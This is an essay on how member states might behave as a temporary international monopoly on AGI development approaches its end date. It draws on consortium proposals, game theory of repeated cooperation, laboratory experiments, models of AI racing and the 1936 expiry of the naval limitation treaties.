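# How states behave when an international monopoly on advanced AI development is about to end

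## The proposed monopoly and the problem of its last years

An AGI consortium is a proposed international organisation that would hold the sole right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Its member states would pool money, researchers and computing equipment in one project and forbid anyone in their territory to compete with it. The aim is usually to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a race between countries or companies. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. In most versions of the idea, the exclusive right is temporary. Its end is called the sunset, and member states would know years in advance that it was coming. They could use those years to build national programs openly or to start forbidden work secretly. If enough of them lost faith in the arrangement, they could also abandon it early.

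No international monopoly on advanced AI development exists, so there is no direct evidence of how states behave when one is about to end. The indirect evidence comes from theory and laboratory experiments on cooperation with a known end, older treaties and monopolies that approached an expiry date, and a few recent models and proposals for AI. How much of this evidence applies depends on what a consortium would forbid, and the published designs differ considerably on that.

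### Two designs for a monopoly, and one for a halt

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, heavily guarded institution that alone could work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Later writers cite the paper as the origin of the idea. The proposal would limit how much computation everyone else could use to train a model. Developers train a model by running data through a vast number of arithmetic operations that gradually adjust its internal settings. The number of operations, written FLOP, is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested outlawing any training run outside the consortium above about 10^24 FLOP.

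Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs, and would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also track specialised chips and withhold them, along with the equipment to make them, from countries that stay out or cheat. AI with a narrow purpose, such as reading medical images or spotting fraud, would remain unrestricted. Members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to attract countries that would otherwise have neither the technology nor a say in it. They deliberately set aside political feasibility and give no end date for the monopoly.

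The philosopher William MacAskill made a much more detailed proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research organisation Forethought published as work in progress. He models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

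Under the proposal, members hold equity and vote in proportion to it. The United States gets 52 percent, the other eight founders get 15 percent between them, and all countries in good standing share 10 percent. Countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries get votes with their shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what constraints to build into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill would also divide the data centres and the trained models among the founders to guard against an American takeover.

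In return, members would do no training above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approves and supervises it. Non-members that respect this limit would get cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the profits, while those that ignore it would lose all AI-related trade.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which, at first, nobody would develop frontier AI. They think superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban research that makes general AI more capable. Any cluster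 of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty mentions a joint project only as one possible condition for lifting the limits later.

The difference between a halt and a consortium matters in the end-game, the last period before the agreement expires, when members have little future cooperation left to lose. A halt keeps the frontier roughly where it is, and no member gets ahead of it. In a consortium, engineers from the member states keep advancing the frontier inside one institution, so when the agreement expires there are advances that members could take with them.

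### Why the exclusive right is temporary

MacAskill asks for at least a short-term monopoly because a developer with no close rival can slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be very valuable. He also wants to avoid locking in major decisions, so he proposes an interim treaty, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045. Scher and colleagues set no date, but they also intend their halt to last only while AI development remains catastrophically dangerous. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing power, would likewise let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe.

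Technical progress would weaken a monopoly in any case. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a computation threshold that holds back some capability today would have to be 243 times lower in five years, and about 59,000 times lower in ten, to keep holding it back. Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this and proposed that the consortium keep lowering its threshold. But a falling threshold eventually reaches ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could police those, or ought to. They propose banning research into better methods instead. A consortium can't do that because it exists to do such research, so it can only try to keep the results secret.

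Presumably there is also a political reason. A state that gave up frontier AI for good would have to trust the consortium's majority indefinitely, and in MacAskill's version one country holds that majority.

### Where lawful preparation stops

The text a state signed determines whether its conduct before the sunset counts as preparation or as a violation. MacAskill's draft essentially forbids only oversized training runs. Members may build data centres and power stations, train engineers and buy frontier chips, and the draft lists the right to buy these chips as a benefit of membership.

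By then, a member could quickly break the rules using chips it owns legally. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a member with a million of them could pass 10^27 FLOP in about a month. By contrast, the largest unmonitored cluster allowed under the Scher agreement, sixteen H100s, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let a state lawfully withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still stop it, by force if necessary, if it then worked towards superintelligence. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, so it leaves open whether members could leave and what they could keep, even though they would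 have the most to take with them under that design.

### Open preparation

The mildest danger is that members prepare for the monopoly to end. Those with capital, electricity and engineers would gain most from preparing, the United States most of all, because half of the project's computing power would be on its territory and the companies MacAskill mentions as possible contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have American owners. Small members have little to prepare with, and for them the monopoly's end would mostly mean losing a vote.

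A member may prepare to leave without intending to do so. MacAskill writes that before a consortium exists, American allies could push Washington to share control by threatening to build a rival program, an "Airbus for AGI", or by buying as many chips as they can and promising to use them only in a joint project. He doesn't discuss the end of the project, but members could make the same moves when they negotiate permanent terms. A government might stockpile chips to get a better deal without ever planning to train anything.

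The other members would see most of this preparation, because large data centres are hard to hide and advanced chips come from very few suppliers. They could not see its purpose from outside, since a cluster that serves paying customers until the sunset can train a frontier model the next day. A cautious government may therefore prepare because its neighbours are preparing, and nobody can be punished because none of them has broken a rule. MAGIC would block one form of preparation by making its scientists sign clauses that bar them from similar projects once they leave. It is unclear whether those clauses could outlast the monopoly, and a state that wanted its experts back would have good reason to argue that they could not.

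### Secret breakout

A breakout occurs when a member secretly or suddenly starts development that the agreement forbids. It benefits a state that can finish before the other members stop it. Whether a state can do so depends first on its catch-up time, which is how long it needs to reach the frontier. A long catch-up time gives the other members a long response window to detect the breakout and respond before it succeeds.

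Scher and colleagues concede that this window may be short even under their treaty, because it preserves existing chips. They say that if members scrapped the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A consortium would keep the chips and add a workforce that knows the latest methods, so the window would probably be even shorter, unless the project was so far ahead that nobody could catch up quickly.

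As the monopoly's end approaches, states have less to lose by cheating but also less to gain. A state expelled with eight years left loses eight years of shared models and profits, while one expelled with six months left loses very little. Cheating at that point also gains a state only a six-month head start, because it could lawfully start developing advanced AI six months later anyway. If AI is about as important as electricity, that head start is probably not worth the risk. MacAskill also describes a world in which political leaders take an "intelligence explosion" seriously, with the efficiency of AI methods improving 100,000-fold within a year. Leaders who believed that would see a six-month lead as decisive.

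Other states are more likely to detect a large effort than a small one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project that gathered many such people and chips, but a small team exploring an unconventional method on ordinary hardware could well escape notice. Their treaty adds asylum for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a suspected state must open a site within 24 hours. But these inspections need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could block a visit to its own facilities.

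A breakout could also come from the leader. MacAskill's safeguards are aimed at the case where the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. This would be sudden and visible, and the others would have very little time to respond.

### Collapse

The third danger is that members stop complying before the agreed end, one after another or all at once, even if no one has cheated. Scher and colleagues suggest this might start when world leaders weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds under the agreement against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion alone is enough to make leaders weigh these risks. Scher and colleagues also expect that if one country withdrew to race, others might follow.

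When the monopoly ends, whoever is closest to the frontier gains relative to the rest. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Years of exclusive work by the consortium would change that order in favour of whoever ended up with its models and staff. Companies and non-members that the ban had held back would also gain some freedom, but it is hard to name anyone who would be safer.

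A collapse would be easy to see, since governments would announce it or openly break the rules, but seeing it would be of limited use by then because enforcement relies on members who still want the agreement. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues note that the sanctions that followed did not stop its program. The treaty survived the loss of one small member, but a consortium that lost a member with 52 percent of the votes and half of the computers would be in a much worse position.

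### The diplomatic position in December 2026

There is still no consortium, and the United States and China have only begun to talk about AI incidents. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations. Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert.

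The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Trump spoke against global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither this principle nor the incident channel limits anyone's training runs.

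China has meanwhile founded its own international AI organisation. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that it began in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and that Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI.

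## Cooperation with a known last round: the proof and the experiments

Members of a consortium would have least to lose by cheating just before the sunset. But according to a well-known argument in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the trouble would begin on the first day. If all the players are rational and know which round will be the last, they will not cooperate in that round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The argument is valid, but its assumptions are demanding, and people who play such games for money behave quite differently, at least for a long time.

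### The proof

The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed not to develop frontier AI on their own. In every round, each state either cooperates (keeps the agreement) or defects (breaks it) before seeing the other's choice. For a treaty, a round is roughly the time other members need to notice a violation and respond. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units, with the first state's payoff first.

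| | Second state cooperates | Second state defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First state cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If there is only one round, a state that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

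In a repeated game, each state can try to deter defection by threatening to punish it later. But suppose there are ten rounds and both states know it. No punishment can follow round ten, so both defect in it, whatever has happened before. In round nine, each state knows that it will get 1 in round ten whatever it does now, which adds 1 to every number in the table. Defecting still pays more, giving 6 rather than 4 if the other state cooperates and 2 rather than 1 if it defects. The same reasoning applies to round eight, where the last two rounds add a fixed 2.

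In general, if both states will defect in the last *k* rounds no matter what, those rounds add *k* to every payoff in the round before them. Adding a constant cannot change which choice is better, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each state ends up with 10 points instead of 30. This reasoning from the end is called backward induction, and it also works for a thousand rounds.

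The proof assumes a known end, a one-round game with a single equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality. Common knowledge of rationality means that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If the players don't know which round is last, for example because the end is random, they have no final round to reason backward from. The other two assumptions can fail even when everyone knows the end date.

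### Doubt about what the other side will do

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described the chain-store paradox. A chain has branches in twenty towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. A price war is worthwhile only if it scares off rivals in later towns. No town comes after the twentieth, so the chain shares the market there and, by backward induction, in every earlier town. Every rival therefore opens a shop. Selten accepted the logic but thought a sensible manager would fight the early rivals and stop only near the end.

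The leading members of a consortium would be in a similar position to the chain. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and much of their value comes from deterring later violations. In the consortium's last year, there may be no later violations worth deterring.

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that cooperation can be rational even with a known last round, if players are unsure about one another's options, motives or behaviour. A simplified version shows how little doubt can be enough. Suppose a selfish state believes with probability *p* that its partner is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Otherwise, it assumes, the partner always defects. With *H* rounds left, the state can defect at once, or it can cooperate until the last round and defect then.

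Trying cooperation costs the state one point if the partner always defects, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first of those rounds. If the partner is a conditional cooperator, waiting gains the state 2(*H* − 1) points. Waiting is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/(2*H* − 1). With ten rounds left that is just over 5 percent, with three rounds left it is 20 percent, and with two it is 33 percent. In the last round no amount of trust is enough. (The full theory is harder, because a selfish partner also has reason to imitate a conditional cooperator, but it too has players cooperating for most of the game and defecting near the end.)

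For a treaty, the number of rounds left depends on how fast members can detect and respond to a violation. If that takes six months, then a year before the sunset they have two rounds left and must believe there is at least a 33 percent chance that a partner is reliable. If it takes one month, they have twelve rounds left and about 4 percent is enough. Better inspection could therefore postpone the end-game even if it didn't change anyone's motives.

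### Games with more than one equilibrium

Backward induction also fails if the last round has more than one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game has equilibria whose average payoff comes close to any feasible payoff that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet those conditions because it has only one equilibrium, but it can if the players have one more option.

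Suppose each state can also sabotage the other's data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could restrain the United States and China.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −1 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −1 |
| **First sabotages** | −1, −3 | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

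Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage is now one as well, because a state under attack loses 2 if it strikes back and 3 if it doesn't. Suppose the game lasts two rounds and both states plan to cooperate in round one, then defect in round two if both cooperated and sabotage otherwise. Either outcome in round two is an equilibrium, so neither state has a reason to depart from the plan in that round. A state that cooperates in round one gets 3 in that round and 1 in the next, for a total of 4, while a state that defects gets 5 and then −2, for a total of 3. Both states therefore cooperate in round one, even though they know exactly when the game ends.

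The weakness of this plan is that after a defection, both states would rather forget it and take 1 each in the final round than carry out the threat and take −2. If each expects the other to agree to that, the threat is empty and neither cooperates in round one. Benoit and Krishna (1993) found in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that some games still have efficient equilibria that survive renegotiation. A threat is more likely to survive renegotiation if the victim gains from carrying it out. For instance, members might agree that a violator's share of the consortium's chips goes to the others, who would then have no reason to forgive.

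### What people do in the laboratory

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and changed anonymous opponents after each game. Mutual cooperation paid each student 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one defected, that student got 145 and the other lost 50.

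The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect near the end. In the first game, only two of the eighteen pairs showed steady cooperation followed by lasting defection. In the last game, seventeen did. Selten and Stoecker saw this as a problem for explanations based on doubt about the other player, which predict that pattern from the start. The students also learned to defect a little before their opponents. On average, they intended to make the first defection in round 9.2 of the thirteenth game and round 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. By then the average was 5.5 in one group of six and still 9.0 in another. Selten and Stoecker couldn't tell whether the trend would eventually have eliminated cooperation or levelled off.

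Later experiments seemed to contradict one another. In one from 1993, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5 as players gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one at New York University. Students in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. Each game had four or eight rounds and either "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. The difficult payoffs created a larger temptation to defect and a larger loss for a player who cooperated while the other defected.

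The table shows how often they cooperated. The "trust needed" column shows the study's measure of how likely a player must think the partner is to be a conditional cooperator before conditional cooperation does as well as constant defection.

| Version | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
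| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round one. If people cooperated in long games only because they found it hard to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more. Cooperation depended instead on how much it was worth compared with the risk, and a longer game helps because it makes cooperation worth more.

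Embrey and colleagues also explained the contradiction between the earlier studies. Beginners switch back and forth, but with practice they settle on a threshold, cooperating until a certain round and defecting from then on, or earlier if the partner defects. This removes many early defections, so cooperation appears to grow. Meanwhile, the thresholds move earlier, because the best reply to someone who will defect in round seven is to defect in round six. In the easy eight-round game, the most common breaking point moved only one round earlier for every ten games. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with a model of how each student learned, first-round cooperation in this version could still be above 80 percent, while in the other three it soon fell below 10 percent.

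A month-long online experiment suggests that the trend toward earlier defection can stop altogether. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. First defections came earlier each day for about a week, and then the pattern stopped changing. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent.

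Cooperation seems to have lasted because 36 players, almost 40 percent, persistently refused to defect first. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. The rest learned that such people were common and found it profitable to cooperate with them until the last two or three rounds. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled completely without persistent cooperators, and the critical share was around 10 percent. Some players who had started with good intentions gave up, and one complained of "being cheated over and over again in the final rounds". The conditions were favourable, though, because the payoffs made cooperation relatively attractive and the players could guess that they would meet the same people again.

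### Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets the highest payoff by defecting while the other cooperates. This may not describe AI development if racing can cause a disaster that also hits the winner. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this case. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever may strike at any time, and the risk never falls as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens.

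A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means always going at full speed, and "pacing" broadly means letting safety catch up and then moving no faster than it does. The firms' choice depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster they would face in a permanent race, adjusted for how much they care about the future.

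If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms only race. That expression is the extra growth in profits that both get from racing together instead of pacing together. Both therefore prefer the race, and for them it poses no dilemma, because they don't count the harm to everyone else.

If the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, except in the borderline case, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a slight leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain from holding back for a while even against a rival that never slows down. The danger it avoids outweighs the part of its lead that it loses. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half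 of full speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

These firms have no deadline, but we can use the model to infer what a sunset would probably do. If the risk is low, a ban works only as long as someone enforces it, and a race starts when it ends. If the risk is high and everybody knows it, the end of the ban changes little, because racing is just as dangerous afterwards. If the risk is intermediate, there are two equilibria, so backward induction doesn't determine the outcome. A fixed end date could still do harm in that case by giving every member a reason to expect the others to start racing that day. A second agreement, or just a credible announcement that nobody plans to start, might be enough to prevent a race.

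Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing then builds up a lead before its rival can react. Restraint is impossible at low risk and possible at high risk, whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, it is possible only if the delay is short enough. With the same values of α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6 above the safety limit, the longest delay that allows restraint works out at about 0.09 units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.61. Governments that are more afraid of AI can therefore sustain restraint with slower inspections. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting independent evaluators inside the firms to shorten the delay, and a consortium could put inspectors in its members' laboratories for the same reason.

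### Monitoring and trust

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, examines what each side believes about the other. Two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and disaster can strike only while at least one is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, backward induction encourages restraint. Once the danger outweighs the profit from going further, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too, so the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium.

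If each firm is slow to learn what the other is doing, racing forever can become an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival responds. Faster monitoring removes this equilibrium, but both firms still go somewhat too far because each would like the other to stop first.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that keeps racing whatever happens. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while if it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Better monitoring can make things worse at these levels, because a firm that would soon learn the other had stopped loses little by racing until it has proof, and if both wait for proof, neither stops.

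In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Stopping together is an equilibrium if news takes, on average, either more than about 2.3 times or less than about 0.56 times as long as a disaster would take to arrive in a race. It is not an equilibrium for delays between those two values.

Uncertainty between governments can support or destroy cooperation, depending on what they suspect about each other. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that the partner is a stubborn cooperator is enough to support cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, the suspicion is that the rival is a stubborn racer, and it destroys cooperation.

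The model fits a temporary monopoly badly in one respect, because its firms can never resume once they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support either earlier restraint or a longer race. They also note that if the danger persists after everyone stops, a severe but constant risk no longer restrains anyone, since stopping doesn't remove it. Governments might reason this way if powerful models had already leaked.

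### From students and firms to governments

The gradual shift towards earlier defection probably doesn't carry over to a consortium, because students learned it by going through the ending many times with different partners, and a government would go through it only once. But the high levels of cooperation were also partly learned. In the three ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, the average first defection in the first game came between rounds 1.5 and 4.6, so beginners often defected long before the last round. Governments have more time to think than the students did, and they can talk, sign treaties and inspect each other, which the students couldn't. Even so, I wouldn't use the later games to predict how states that have never done this before would behave.

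States also have more to lose than the students did. A student who trusted the wrong partner lost one round's earnings and could then retaliate, while a state that fell behind in AI might never catch up. In the ten-round example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish state would cooperate if it saw at least a 5 percent chance that its partner was reliable. If the payoff from being cheated once were -19 instead of 0, it would need to see a 53 percent chance. Leaders who think that a short lead in AI is decisive should therefore be much less willing to cooperate near the end than the players in any of these experiments.

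A consortium also can't count on having enough persistent cooperators. Among many anonymous players, a 40 percent minority can make cooperation worthwhile for everyone else. But with only two decisive states, the outcome depends on each one. If the two governments were drawn at random from the players Mao and colleagues studied, both would be persistent cooperators 16 percent of the time. Governments aren't random draws, and they change, so the leader in office when the agreement expires may not be the one who signed it.

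The models of firms leave out other things that matter to states. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and they note that restraint becomes easier if the players care about more than their own profits, as governments presumably do. If military rivalry makes one side's progress more harmful to the other, β rises and both gain less from racing together. With a constant hazard, a higher β lowers the risk at which restraint becomes possible but doesn't change the risk at which racing stops being an equilibrium. Rival states would therefore be more likely than firms to be in the range between these two levels of risk, where the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

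Both models also assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is, but governments may well disagree. A member that thinks disaster is unlikely has reason to race as soon as the ban ends, and perhaps before. More worried members would then have to decide whether the danger is great enough to justify holding back alone.

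## The naval limitation treaties and their expiry in 1936

The closest historical case of an arms limit with a published end date is a pair of naval treaties that expired on 31 December 1936. Five powers agreed in Washington in 1922 to stop competing in battleships, and the three largest agreed in London in 1930 to extend the limits to smaller warships. Every navy knew the end date years ahead and could plan for it, and most of that planning was legal. While the treaties were still in force, Japan legally designed the largest battleships ever built.

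### What the treaties limited

The Washington treaty mainly concerned capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (official text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, from Foreign Relations of the United States). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the powers could not lay down (formally start building) any for ten years. There were no inspectors, but each power had to tell the others when it laid down and completed a replacement ship, and how large the ship would be.

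The London treaty extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936, except for a few that France and Italy still had a right to build (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps). The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The table lists the limits from both treaties, in tons.

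| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

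The London treaty limited four more classes of ship. Japan got almost 70 percent of the American total across those classes, but its government had to give way on heavy cruisers. Kato Hiroharu, the chief of the naval general staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty, according to *London Naval Conference* by Japan's National Diet Library.

### How the expiry worked

The London treaty expired automatically on 31 December 1936, except for some rules on submarine warfare and aircraft carriers, and its members promised to meet in 1935 to write a successor. Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, that treaty could end on the same date at the earliest. It would continue unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five. A government that wanted it to end on 31 December 1936 had to give notice by 31 December 1934. If it waited until June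 1935, the treaty would last until June 1937.

Japan gave notice to terminate the naval treaty less than thirteen years after signing it, and the treaty lapsed shortly before its fifteenth anniversary. Later accounts sometimes get these dates wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how an AI treaty might end, places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period.

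The London treaty also allowed navies to have a good deal of new tonnage under construction when its limits ended. Its ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines applied to completed ships on 31 December 1936, the treaty's last day. Members could start replacing destroyers that would not reach retirement age until 1938, and cruisers and submarines that would not reach it until 1939.

### The United States builds up to the limit

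At the end of 1933 the US Navy had 372 ships, but 288 were over-age, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966). Its modern ships totaled 708,550 tons, about 60 percent of the 1,186,000 tons the treaties allowed.

In March 1934 Congress passed *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*, better known as the Vinson-Trammell Act. It set the size of the navy at the treaty limits and authorised the president to start one aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines before 31 December 1936, "or as soon thereafter as he may deem it advisable". He could replace other old ships whenever the treaties permitted. If the United States signed a new agreement with lower limits, he could suspend most of the program.

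Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that the Act provided no money for ships and that he hoped the 1935 conference would extend the limits. The Act was lawful and public, but it was partly a response to the treaties' approaching expiry. According to a January 1934 newspaper report, *Full Strength* (Papers Past), observers expected the bill to pass because the president supported it and because Japan was preparing to ask for equality in 1935. The program called for 102 ships over eight years, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Vinson-Trammel Act*, so it would run well past the expiry date. It would finally give the United States the fleet the treaties allowed if they survived, and would leave it with busy shipyards and experienced workers if they didn't.

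### Japan gives notice

American, British and Japanese delegates held preliminary talks in London from October to December 1934. Japan wanted to abolish the ratios, and the other two refused. On 19 December Japan's Privy Council passed a resolution on the notice of termination (*Resolution of Privy Council*, 1934, Japan Center for Asian Historical Records). The news caused "great rejoicings" in the navy, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934). Ambassador Hirosi Saito delivered the notice in Washington on 29 December, two days before the deadline for the earliest possible exit.

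Saito included an explanation with the notice. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, that none had agreed, and that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

Japan's notice was lawful, and American officials accepted that. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, advised Washington not to blame Japan publicly for "doing something she has a legal right to do" and suggested emphasising that the treaties would remain in force until the end of 1936. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Time reported that the whole world had long expected the move.

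### The Yamato designs

Japanese naval architects prepared 24 designs for a new battleship in 1934 and 1935, according to the warship reference site Navypedia. The designs ranged from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, and some had 18.1-inch guns. The treaty limits were 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The planners expected the United States to keep its battleships small enough to pass through the Panama Canal, and reasoned that a larger Japanese ship could carry heavier guns than any American one. They settled the main features by October 1935 and finished the design in March 1937. The resulting Yamato-class ships displaced about 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns.

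None of this design work broke the treaty, which banned building or acquiring oversized ships but did not mention designing them. Japan laid down the first ship, Yamato, on 4 November 1937 and the second, Musashi, on 29 March 1938, according to the ship list in *Yamato class battleships*. By then Japan was no longer bound by treaty limits or required to report when it laid down a ship.

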